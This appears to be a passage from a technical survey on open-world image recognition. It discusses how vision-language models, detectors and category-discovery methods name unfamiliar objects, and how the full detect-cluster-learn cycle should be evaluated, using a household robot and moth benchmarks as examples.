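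Tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues showed that a generated picture of a ladle can have the correct label and still be a poor training example. Small-loss selection would probably keep such pictures because they are easy to learn.

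## Naming unfamiliar objects with vision-language models

The robot that Mancini and colleagues taught from web pictures needed a person to check the name of each unknown object. A vision-language model can often supply the right name by itself. But even a model that handles tens of thousands of words only partly removes the problem of unknown classes and the need for open-world recognition, for reasons that depend on how it arrives at a name.

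### Choosing a word from a list

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce feature vectors in the same space. Training moves each image close to its own caption and away from the captions of other images. To classify a picture, the software puts every word on a list into a phrase such as "a photo of a hammer" and picks the word whose phrase lies closest to the picture:

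answer = the word c on the list with the highest similarity(image, "a photo of a c")

Suppose the list holds the robot's twenty kitchen classes. A photograph of a hammer has a similarity of 0.22 with "spatula", 0.19 with "scissors" and 0.17 with each of the other words. CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before softmax, so "spatula" gets a probability of 0.85. If someone adds the word "hammer", which has a similarity of 0.29, "hammer" gets a probability of 0.999. The new class needs no training pictures, and adding it does not cause the usual kind of forgetting because the network does not change.

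### Why a word list is still a closed set

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that recognition with models such as CLIP is still closed-set, but is now limited by the list of names the model is given rather than by the classes in its training data. CLIP's training data probably included thousands of images of hammers, but the model cannot label an object "hammer" if the word is not on the list.

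They tested six models of this type on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names on the list and then with the correct name removed, so that any answer in the second round was an error. When they set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of accepted answers were correct. Their counts imply that this threshold accepted wrong answers for 53% to 69% of the images whose correct name had been removed. Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct meant rejecting at least 88% of the correct answers.

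The test is somewhat too harsh, because ImageNet contains near-synonyms such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", and many of its photographs show several objects. Kisel and colleagues found more than one listed object in 38% of the images they relabelled. If the test removes "desk" from the list of names for a photograph of a desk and a monitor, it counts "monitor" as an error, even though that answer is reasonable. But even if the best model accepted every image with several listed objects, and all of those answers were reasonable, it would still have accepted roughly a quarter of the other images.

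### The cost of adding words

Trying to fix this by putting every possible word on the list can cause new errors, because each additional word may score higher than the right one. When Miller and colleagues added related words from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, the models became less accurate and worse at rejecting unlisted objects.

*Vocabulary-free Image Classification* (Conti, Fini and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP with much longer lists of candidate words. It measured clustering accuracy, grouping images by the word CLIP assigned them, so a synonym didn't lower the score as long as CLIP used it consistently.

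| Words on the list | Pets | Food | Flowers | Average of ten collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct class names | 88.0% | 89.9% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| 117,000 names from WordNet | 52.0% | 40.9% | 58.3% | 32.6% |
| 234,000 English words | 44.4% | 30.9% | 64.0% | 30.4% |

The answers that generative models write also depend on the options they are given. Kisel and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four names for each image, including the original ImageNet label. It chose that label 99.6% of the time when the other three names were random and 90.7% of the time when they were easily confused with it. When given all 1,000 names, it chose the original label 74.7% of the time.

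Another remedy is to add options that mean "none of these". Miller and colleagues used meaningless strings such as "braxl" and treated an image as unknown if it matched one of them best. With 2,500 strings, the model ImageBind gave 54% fewer wrong answers for images whose correct name was missing from the list. However, its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some images of listed objects also matched a string best. Using random vectors instead of strings with another model, SigLIP, removed 95% of the errors but lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 21.1%. For some models, the strings mostly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway.

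A large vocabulary therefore makes it easier to add a class, but the robot still has to detect that an object is unknown. It could use a short list of words for everyday objects and check a longer list only when it rejects every word on the short one. This would help with a corkscrew that matches no kitchen word well, but not with a hammer that the robot misclassifies as a spatula with high confidence.

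### Finding candidate words for each image

CaSED, the method that Conti and colleagues proposed in 2023, builds a short list for each picture. It searches a database of 54.8 million captions for the ten closest to the image and extracts candidate names from them. It then scores each candidate c by

score(c) = 0.7 × image score + 0.3 × caption score

The image score measures how well a candidate name matches the picture, and the caption score measures how well the name matches the average of the ten captions. Both scores are softmax probabilities. Suppose the picture shows a cassowary, a large flightless bird, and the candidates are "bird", "cassowary" and "fowl". If their image scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and their caption scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, "cassowary" is chosen because its combined score is 0.46, compared with 0.44 for "bird".

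CaSED reached 43.1% on the measure in the table, well above CLIP with a whole dictionary but far below CLIP with the right names. Caption quality mattered more than quantity, since one source with 10.3 million captions did slightly better (44.0%) than the whole database.

CaSED names each image independently, so it may name one picture "cassowary" and the next "Casuarius", the bird's scientific name. An open-world system that created a class for every new name would then have two classes for one bird.

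### Answers that are right but too general

A generative model can name an object without a list of candidate names. An image network turns the picture into feature vectors, and a language model uses these and a question to write the answer piece by piece. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such models on ten image collections with the question "What type of object is in this image?"

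Scoring free answers is difficult because "couch" and "sofa" are both right. Conti and colleagues used four measures. The first checks whether the answer contains the exact label, and the second uses a language model to judge whether the answer is correct. The third compares the meaning of the label with that of the whole answer, and the fourth compares it with that of the closest part of the answer. The table gives the first two for Qwen2VL 7B, one of the better models, next to CLIP's accuracy when it had the correct list.

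| Images | Judged correct | Contains the exact label | CLIP with the correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 78.7% | 46.4% | 76.4% |
| Textures, actions, satellite images | 42.6% | 10.3% | 56.0% |
| Flowers, food, pets | 64.0% | 34.6% | 85.0% |
| Car and aircraft models | 63.0% | 0.8% | 51.7% |

The last row shows the typical error. "A plane" is a correct answer for a photograph of a Boeing 737-200, but it would not help a robot tell one aircraft model from another. (The exact label is also a strict standard here, because the car labels include the year of production.)

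Telling the models to "be specific" increased the number of wrong answers. Asking about the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", worked better and turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones. But someone must first know that the object is a flower. Between 30% and 60% of the answers counted as wrong matched something else in the picture, according to an automatic tagging system.

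A model that gives a general answer can sometimes produce the specific name too. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort answers into six categories: wrong, no answer, generic, less specific, specific and more specific. For a photograph of a Samoyed, "dog" is generic. Almost 75% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers for cars and aircraft were generic. But when the researchers sampled 64 answers per image and kept the best one, the answers were far more specific. This result is an upper limit, because picking the best answer requires the correct label, and some of the 64 may have been lucky guesses.

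Angheben and colleagues measure correctness as the share of responses that are not wrong. Each of these responses scores 0.25 if it gives no answer, 0.5 if it is generic, 0.75 if it is less specific and 1 if it falls in either of the last two levels. Specificity is the average of these scores. If two of ten responses are wrong, six are generic and two are specific, correctness is 0.8 and specificity is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/8, or 0.625.

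One training method has the model answer several times for each image and rewards the answers that are as good as the best attempt. The answer "bird" earns no reward if another attempt produces "golden-winged warbler", but it does if the model can't do better, so the method doesn't encourage guessing. After training only on birds, the model gave more specific answers for other subjects too, without making more errors.

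*Fine-R1* (2026) trains a model to reason about visible details before it answers, using four labelled images per class. When the model chose from a list of its training classes, it was right 91.7% of the time, 7.7 percentage points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method also helped with classes outside the training set, but it still needs labelled images for training.

### Larger models

Kisel and colleagues compared large generative models with ordinary classifiers on their relabelled images from 625 ImageNet classes. To score a free answer, they converted it to the closest of the 1,000 class names. GPT-4o reached 77.6% when naming freely and 82.4% when given the list of names, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 90.0%. Qwen3-VL, an open model, did slightly better without the list (76.7%) than with it (74.4%). By this measure, free naming therefore reduces accuracy little,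 if at all, but the conversion relies on a list of correct names that a robot in a new house does not have.

The models sometimes gave names outside the list even though the prompt told them to choose from it. These off-list answers would be a poor warning that an object is unknown. GPT-4o gave such names for only 16% of the images that showed no listed object, and only about 13% of its off-list answers came from those images.

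GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are generally stronger. *MarrBench* (2026) tests newer models on classic vision tasks, such as outlining glands in tissue and marking defects on a circuit board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. All ten models tested did worse on real images than on computer-generated images (40.8 against 73.8 for Gemini). On the circuit board, Gemini marked both defects, while Claude and GPT missed the less visible one. These tasks differ from naming an unfamiliar object, so the scores are only indirect evidence that fine visual detail remains difficult.

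### Naming a group of images

Category discovery sorts images into numbered groups. Semantic category discovery, a term used by He and colleagues, also gives unlabelled images names from an open vocabulary. Working with whole groups helps because a wrong name for one image can be corrected using the other images in its group.

A typical procedure starts with candidate words from a dictionary such as WordNet or from a language model. CLIP picks the best word for each image, and a vote within each group of images decides the group's name. Suppose a group contains seven hammer pictures, and CLIP labels three of them "hammer", two "mallet", one "gavel" and one "spatula". The group is named "hammer", although CLIP was right about fewer than half of the pictures. The system then drops words that won no vote, reassigns every image using the shorter list, regroups the images and repeats the vote.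 *What's in a Name?* alternates between clustering and voting in this way.

The same word may get the most votes in two groups. Suppose "hammer" gets five votes and "mallet" two in the first group, while they get four and three in the second. If each name can be used only once, naming the first group "hammer" and the second "mallet" matches eight votes, and the reverse matches only six. The first assignment is correct if the second group shows mallets. If clustering has split the hammers into two groups, one group gets the wrong name, and the system should have merged them.

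Voting also fails when CLIP makes the same mistake on most pictures in a group. If it labels most pictures of hammers "mallet", the whole group gets that name.

A generative model can process a whole group of images at once, but this may hide errors in the grouping. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time, accuracy on the original ImageNet labels rose from 75.8% with mixed images to 86.0% when all ten had the same original label. On the corrected labels, it rose only from 80.8% to 84.6%. The model tended to give every image in a batch the same name, even when some showed something else, so a corkscrew in a group of hammers could easily be named a hammer.

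*Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (2026) describes CIRCLE, a method that shows a large multimodal model unlabelled example images. The model gives each image a pseudo-label, then revises the labels over several rounds, using the other examples as context. CIRCLE required no training and gave better open-world results than CLIP-type models.

### Detectors and segmenters that take words

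A word-prompted detector applies the same comparison to every box it draws in a scene. If someone types "hammer", the detector looks for regions whose features match the word. YOLO-World is a fast detector of this kind. Meta's SAM 3 also takes words as prompts, but it outlines objects instead of drawing boxes. Some detectors accept example pictures too, and *Multi-Modal Classifiers for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023) found that combining words with pictures improved detection.

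Miller and colleagues tested seven word-prompted detectors on 4,952 COCO images. For each image, they removed the names of all annotated objects from the list of names the detectors could use. The detectors drew between about 23 and 300 boxes per image and gave each one a name from the list. The highest counts mean little, because two detectors returned exactly 300 boxes for every image, apparently their maximum, and most of these boxes may have had low confidence. Confidence scores did not separate correct boxes from errors well. At thresholds that kept 95% of the correct boxes, at most 22% of the accepted boxes were correct.

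The effects of "none of these" options varied widely. With 100 random words as the options, the detector OV-DETR made 84% fewer such errors, and its mAP fell only from 43.0% to 40.1%. With 100 random vectors, another detector, Detic, made no such errors, but its mAP fell from 39.1% to 0.7% because it detected almost nothing.

Other systems locate objects and then name them, so users don't have to type any words. *TAG* (2024) divides a picture into regions using DINOv2 features and names each region by finding the closest caption in a database. Conti, Fini and colleagues extended their approach to image regions in *Vocabulary-free Image Classification and Semantic Segmentation* (2024). *Towards Open-Ended Visual Recognition with Large Language Model* (Yu, Shen and Chen, 2023) uses a language model to write the name of each outlined object. Unlike a detector that labels a hammer "unknown",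 these systems always give it a name, which may be wrong.

### Models as annotators

A model that names objects well enough can replace the human oracle or check the oracle's answers. In Kisel and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators more often when the image was clearer. It gave the annotators' label for 86% of images where they found one listed object and confirmed its original ImageNet label, but for only 38% of images where they had replaced the original label with another.

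Some of these disagreements came from errors in the human labels. Kisel and colleagues had annotators look again at images whose original label the first round had rejected. The annotators saw the original label, the first round's labels and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order, without knowing their sources. They adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or together with an earlier label, in about half of the cases where it had disagreed with the first round. The first round's label turned out to be completely wrong for 51% of the disputed images with a single label.

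The result supports using a model to find labels that people should check again. With 86% agreement on clear images, people would recheck about 140 labels in every 1,000, but they would miss any mistake that the model shares with the annotators. The result does not mean that the model is generally as reliable as a trained person, because the images were unusually difficult and seeing GPT-4o's suggestion may have influenced the annotators.

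### Objects that a vocabulary does not cover

Some objects have no common name, or one that is of little use to the model. Even with the correct list, CLIP grouped only 31.8% of aircraft images correctly, and a label such as "737-200" gives its text network little information about what the aircraft looks like. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) replaces the word with a vector learned from pictures. Training adjusts this vector until a phrase containing it matches the class's images. The robot could represent object 21 this way without knowing the word "hammer", but it would first need a reliable set of pictures of the object.

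Objects newer than the training data cause a different problem, because adding a new product's name to the list helps little if the model was never trained on pictures with that name. *MindWatcher* (2025) describes a model that can look up pictures in a separate database, which its makers update regularly. The database has 50,000 entries, and experts checked the pictures so that more than 99% are correct. People therefore still do the labelling, but centrally. The entries fall into eight categories, including cars, plants and landmarks, but none for tools or household goods, so a new kitchen gadget would be missing.

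No general vocabulary can identify an individual item, such as one person's cup. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a hotel chatbot that greets guests by name. When it meets a new guest, it asks for their name and takes photographs so that it can recognise them next time. A vision-language model can recognise that the guest is a person without these steps, but identifying the guest requires the full cycle of detecting, labelling and learning.

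Small devices limit the choice of model, but a smaller model isn't always much worse. In Conti and colleagues' 2025 tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2VL did almost as well on common objects as the 7-billion version (77.8% and 78.7% judged correct). The 0.5-billion version of LLaVA-OV, which needs about 1 gigabyte of memory at 16 bits per parameter, beat its 7-billion version, 64.4% to 53.2%. A caption database may be a bigger obstacle than model size. If each of CaSED's 54.8 million captions is stored as 768 16-bit numbers, the database fills about 84 gigabytes before compression. A fixed word list is much easier to run on a small device, because the robot can compute the text vectors once, store them and run only CLIP's image network. However, the robot then has to reject any object the list leaves out.

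## Testing the whole cycle

Most results so far measure one step of the cycle, with the earlier steps done correctly. Tests of incremental learning, for example, usually supply clean images with correct labels. In a working robot, each step has to use the previous step's output, including its mistakes.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

Suppose the robot takes 100 pictures of hammers in a month. Its detector flags 80 as unknown and classifies the other 20 as spatulas. It also flags some pictures of mugs by mistake. The clustering step then groups 60 of the hammers with 15 mugs, and the robot learns this group as class 21, so a fifth of the new class's training images are wrong. The 20 missed hammers are probably the ones that look most like spatulas. Because the new class has no examples of such hammers, the robot will tend to miss them again.

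Jafarzadeh and colleagues point out that if clustering merges two classes, their system can't separate them later. If clustering splits a class, each part covers only some of it. For example, one part might contain only hammers seen from the side.

A better detector therefore doesn't always make a better system. Xiang and colleagues trained a network on 94 labelled classes of satellite and aerial images. The network then had to find and learn 95 more classes in an unlabelled mixture of images from known and unknown classes. The table covers combinations of three detectors and three learning methods. LwF uses distillation, and EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old classes.

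| Detector | Detection figure, known images | Detection figure, unknown images | Final accuracy with LwF | With EWC | With iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.2% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Maximum logit | 90.6% | 63.9% | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

ViM beat the maximum softmax probability on both detection figures. It gave the best final accuracy with EWC but finished 16.5 points behind with iCaRL. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so part of the gap may be chance, but nobody could have predicted it from the detection figures. Accuracy before the second stage was 91.3%. The experiment has no matching run with correct labels, so it doesn't show how much of the later drop came from bad clusters and how much from ordinary forgetting.

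Bhatti and colleagues tested detection and incremental learning separately, both on CIFAR-10, and left combining them to future work. At thresholds that rejected 95% of unknown images, a system with ResNet50 features accepted at most 15% of known images, while one with CLIP features accepted up to 62%. The incremental tests used ResNet50, and the best method reached 84.7% accuracy on all ten classes with ten labelled images per new class. A robot that combined the two ResNet50 systems might reject most familiar objects before classifying them. However, the incremental tests retrained the network's last block, which may also have improved detection.

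*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) describes a system that runs the whole cycle on text. The system sorts messages by topic, rejects those that fit no known topic, clusters the rejected messages and learns the clusters as new topics. Parmar and Thakur report a highest average accuracy of 82.5% over four rounds and a minimum of 65.9%. The system names each cluster with a keyword taken from its messages, which a robot can't do with photographs because a picture of a hammer doesn't contain the word "hammer".

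### Deciding which clusters to learn

In Jafarzadeh and colleagues' procedure for learning without a human labeller, a "novelty manager" decides when to cluster the images in the buffer and which clusters to learn. It works in four steps:

- It waits until the buffer holds more than 250 flagged images.
- It runs Finch, a clustering algorithm that links images to their nearest neighbours and doesn't need the number of classes in advance.
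- It passes over clusters with fewer than about 20 images.
- It checks whether each remaining cluster probably shows a single class. Clusters that pass become new classes, and all other images return to the buffer.

The manager has no access to the true classes, so the last step relies on how widely a cluster's images spread around their mean, in distance and in angle. In validation data, clusters that mixed several classes tended to spread more widely. A linear classifier trained on these examples learned which combinations of the two spreads to reject. It might reject a cluster of birds and flowers, which can form because some photographs show both. Higher minimum sizes would give better clusters, but the system would learn more slowly.

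The version with the best results learns new classes with a modified Extreme Value Machine. The original halves the distances to images of other classes, so two known classes can cover all the space between them and leave none for an undiscovered class. Jafarzadeh and colleagues multiply the distances by 0.45 instead of 0.5. If two images from different classes are 10 units apart, each now covers 4.5 units, which leaves a gap of 1 unit. Classes learned from the stream get a larger multiplier because they start with few images and would otherwise reject too many new images.

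### The Open-World Metric

Ordinary accuracy can't score clusters that have no names, and clustering scores don't show whether the system mistook an unknown object for a known one. The Open-World Metric combines the two:

score = (N_KK × accuracy + N_UU × B3) / N

N_KK is the number of known images that the system treats as known, and accuracy is the share of these that it assigns to the right class. N_UU is the number of unknown images that it treats as unknown, including those it puts in classes it discovered, and B3 measures how well it groups them. N is the number of all images, including known images flagged as unknown and unknown images accepted as known, which add nothing to the score.

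To calculate B3, the evaluator finds each image's precision, the share of its group that belongs to the image's class, and its recall, the share of its class that is in its group. B3 is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

Suppose a test has ten pictures of known objects and ten of unknown ones. The robot accepts eight of the known ones and classifies seven of those correctly. It mistakenly accepts four of the unknown ones and flags the other six, three of hammers and three of corkscrews. It then groups the three hammers with one corkscrew and puts the other two corkscrews in a second group.

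The three hammers have a precision of 3/4, the corkscrew grouped with them has 1/4, and the other two corkscrews have 1, so average precision is 0.75. Recall is 1 for the hammers, 1/3 for the first corkscrew and 2/3 for the other two, which averages 0.78. B3 is therefore 0.76, and the score is (8 × 7/8 + 6 × 0.76)/20, or 0.58. Perfect grouping would raise the score only to 0.65, because the six detection errors count as zero.

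If two mugs are wrongly flagged as unknown and grouped with the hammers, they count as two errors but don't lower B3, which covers only unknown images. The metric therefore understates the damage to the hammer cluster, unless the contaminated class causes more errors later in the test.

### Results with 5 to 50 unknown classes

In Jafarzadeh and colleagues' tests, the system knew the 1,000 classes of the 2012 edition of ImageNet. The unknown classes came from 166 in the 2010 edition that are not in the 2012 one. Each stream had 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown images in random order and arrived in batches of 100. The unknown images came from 5, 10, 25 or 50 classes, with 500, 250, 100 or 50 images per class, respectively. The team ran each test five times and scored only the last 1,000 images, to give the system time to learn first.

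The table gives the median scores. The middle columns show three versions that learn without labels. One skips the check on the spread of clusters. The other two do this check with a classifier trained on validation clusters, using either the single best cluster or the best five as examples of good ones.

| Unknown classes | No learning | No check | Check, one good example | Check, five good examples | Learning with labels |
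|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Learning without labels clearly helped, achieving between half and two-thirds of the improvement that labels brought when using the better check in each row. The scores without learning are above zero because recognising known objects earns points, and so does leaving all flagged images in one group. Such a group has perfect recall, but with five equally common classes its precision is 1/5, giving a B3 of 0.33. With 50 classes B3 is only 0.04, which helps explain why the scores in the first column fall.

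The manager worked less well with many small classes. When scoring began in the 50-class test, each unknown class had appeared only about 40 times, so a cluster of 20 required about half of the class's images. A simpler system that learned immediately from flagged images scored 0.49 in this test, more than any version with the manager.

Some clusters made sense but did not match the reference labels. The system learned one class of tree trunks and another of tree tops, while ImageNet labels trees by genus or species. If each cluster were split evenly between two species, its precision would be 1/2, even if one cluster contained only trunks and the other only tops. Jafarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the metric isn't enough by itself and that people should check the clusters.

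Half of the images in these streams showed unknown objects, probably a far larger share than a household robot would encounter. When unknown objects are rare, most flagged images show known ones, as with the bronze dwarfs, so clusters in a real house would probably contain more known objects, such as mugs.

### Leakage

Leakage can make a test too easy or too hard, depending on where the supposedly unknown classes entered the system.

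If the unknown classes were in the data that trained the network's features, the test usually becomes too easy. Rudd and colleagues used features from a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then treated some of these classes as unknown, although the network had already learned to separate them from the rest. Jafarzadeh and colleagues call this test fundamentally flawed. They suggest that it also hid the problem with the Extreme Value Machine's limits, because the features left wide gaps between classes. Their own tests mostly avoid this overlap, but one of their networks learned without labels from photographs of places, which probably include many trees.

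Leakage into the detector's examples of familiar images lowers its score instead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the supposedly unknown class. The network and the detector had both learned from memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar but was marked wrong. This produced an AUROC of 0.326, which rose to 0.911 once the leak was removed.

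The study also describes a way to find such leaks without retraining the network. The method trains a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the suspect class from the known ones. If the classifier succeeds almost perfectly but detectors without labels do badly, the class may have leaked. The method caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Among 24 standard pairs of known and unknown data sets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, a difficult pair that has no such leak. This result is weak evidence about leakage into a network's features, because that kind of leakage tends to improve detection.

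Models trained on images with text are the hardest to test, because their training data may include almost any common object. On CIFAR-10, with frogs, horses, ships and trucks as the unknown classes, Bhatti and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 with CLIP and 0.48 to 0.71 with two networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP has almost certainly seen all four classes in training, but ImageNet also has pictures of frogs, ships and trucks, so leakage alone does not explain CLIP's lead.

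Researchers can reduce this problem if they know what a model was trained on. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) tested BioCLIP, an image-text model for recognising species, only on unknown moths that were not in its training data. BioCLIP, scored by maximum softmax probability, reached an AUROC of 0.902 on moths from the same region as the known ones, compared with 0.850 for a similar network pretrained on ImageNet. Its advantage therefore did not depend on having seen the test species, though it may have seen close relatives. Another approach is to keep changing the test. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a "dynamic" benchmark of species discovery for frontier models, is meant to do this.

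### Tests in changed surroundings

A test can use truly unseen classes and still be too easy if all the pictures come from the same place. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains*, using the same kinds of household object as in their 2020 experiments. They trained the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, DeepNNO and their own clustering-based method on pictures of objects on a bare table, then tested all three on similar pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of object in cluttered rooms, with varied lighting and some objects partly hidden.

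Without a reject option, accuracy on known objects averaged about 65% on the table and 20% in the rooms. With a reject option, it was barely 7% in the rooms, so the systems rejected most of the objects they would otherwise have recognised. Setting the rejection limits with held-out images had worked well on the table but did not prevent this, because those images also showed objects on the table. A robot that learned without labels could then fill its buffer with mugs it already knew, seen in different light, and create a second class for them.

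Fontanel and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make networks depend less on surroundings. One varies the colours and framing of the pictures, another trains the network to work out how far a picture has been rotated, and the third hides the features that helped most. With the third, their own method scored 27.3% in the rooms, still almost 30 points below its result on the table. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown objects. They also warn, though they did not test this, that a system that learns different classes in different places may learn to recognise the place instead of the object. A robot that learned mugs at home and hammers from web pictures would face this risk.

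Changes of this kind also affect newer networks. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DPM, a method based on an image-text model for satellite pictures, detected unknown classes similar to the known ones with an AUROC of 0.912. On aerial pictures, its AUROC fell to 0.605. ViM's fell from 0.904 to 0.507, about the same as guessing.

### Moths as a field test

Insects are a natural test for open-world recognition because over 80% of insect species remain undescribed. For Open-Insect, Chen and colleagues collected photographs of moths from northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America. Each region has 636 to 2,603 known species and three kinds of unknown ones: other moths from the region and its surroundings, moths from Australia, and animals that are not moths.

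Local moths were the hardest to detect because they were more closely related to the known species. In North America, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.867 on local moths and 0.936 on Australian ones. The maximum logit had done better on the Semantic Shift Benchmark but reached only 0.738 on local moths.

Extra training images helped if they resembled the unknown species. In Central America, one method reached 0.901 on local moths after training with moths from other species as examples of unknowns. It reached 0.853 when trained with miscellaneous everyday images instead. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on the background. Hiding the background lowered AUROC only from 0.800 to 0.760, but hiding the moth lowered it to 0.466.

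The most realistic part of the benchmark is a set of 197 photographs from an island in Panama, showing 133 species outside the known list. Based on their DNA, 59 of these species are probably new to science. Scores that worked well on the local moths also tended to work well on the Panama photographs.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, report the best results so far for Central America. Their system learns a separate boundary for each known species, using other moths that resemble it. It reached an AUROC of 0.958 on local moths and 0.961 on the Panama photographs. But its average precision on the Panama photographs was only 0.388, so across much of the threshold range, most of the images it flagged as unknown were of known species. The benchmark has about 18,000 test photographs of known species, and the Panama photographs make up only about 1% of the total.

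The system also uses an image-text model that may have been trained on some of the unknown species. This hardly matters for local moths, where adding the model changed AUROC from 0.959 to 0.958. A version that also uses each photograph's location raised AUROC on Australian moths from 0.987 to 0.997, which is unsurprising because the known species come from Central America. On the Panama photographs, it did slightly worse, at 0.957.

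Open-Insect tests only the detection of new moths, not the later steps of grouping them, naming them and adding them to the system. Its photographs are also sharper than those from most camera traps.

### What a sound test needs

The unknown classes must not appear in any training data, including the data used to pretrain features, and must not be used to choose settings. Fontanel and colleagues chose their settings using only the 11 classes their systems learned first. They treated two as unknown, trained on five, and added the other four one at a time, in pairs or all together. They repeated this with several different divisions of the classes and kept the settings that worked best overall.

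A test should present images as a stream, mix known and unknown objects in realistic proportions, and include several rounds of learning. A single round can't show whether a bad cluster causes errors in later rounds. Some later images should come from new surroundings. Mancini and colleagues' trial with a robot and a red hammer was realistic in this respect, but it produced no accuracy figures.

Each step must use the previous step's actual output. If the detector misses a hammer, the learning step should receive no label for it. A second run with correct labels for the same images, like the one in Jafarzadeh and colleagues' study, shows how much the wrong or missing labels reduce accuracy.

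Evaluators should also count the human work. In the test with five unknown classes, labels raised the score from 0.60 to 0.72. This would take little work if a person only had to name five clusters, but far more if someone had to label all 2,500 unknown images. The camera-trap study in Mozambique did report how many images people labelled, though it tested only one round of updating. A fair comparison would give every system the same number of human answers and include the time people spend checking flagged images of known classes.
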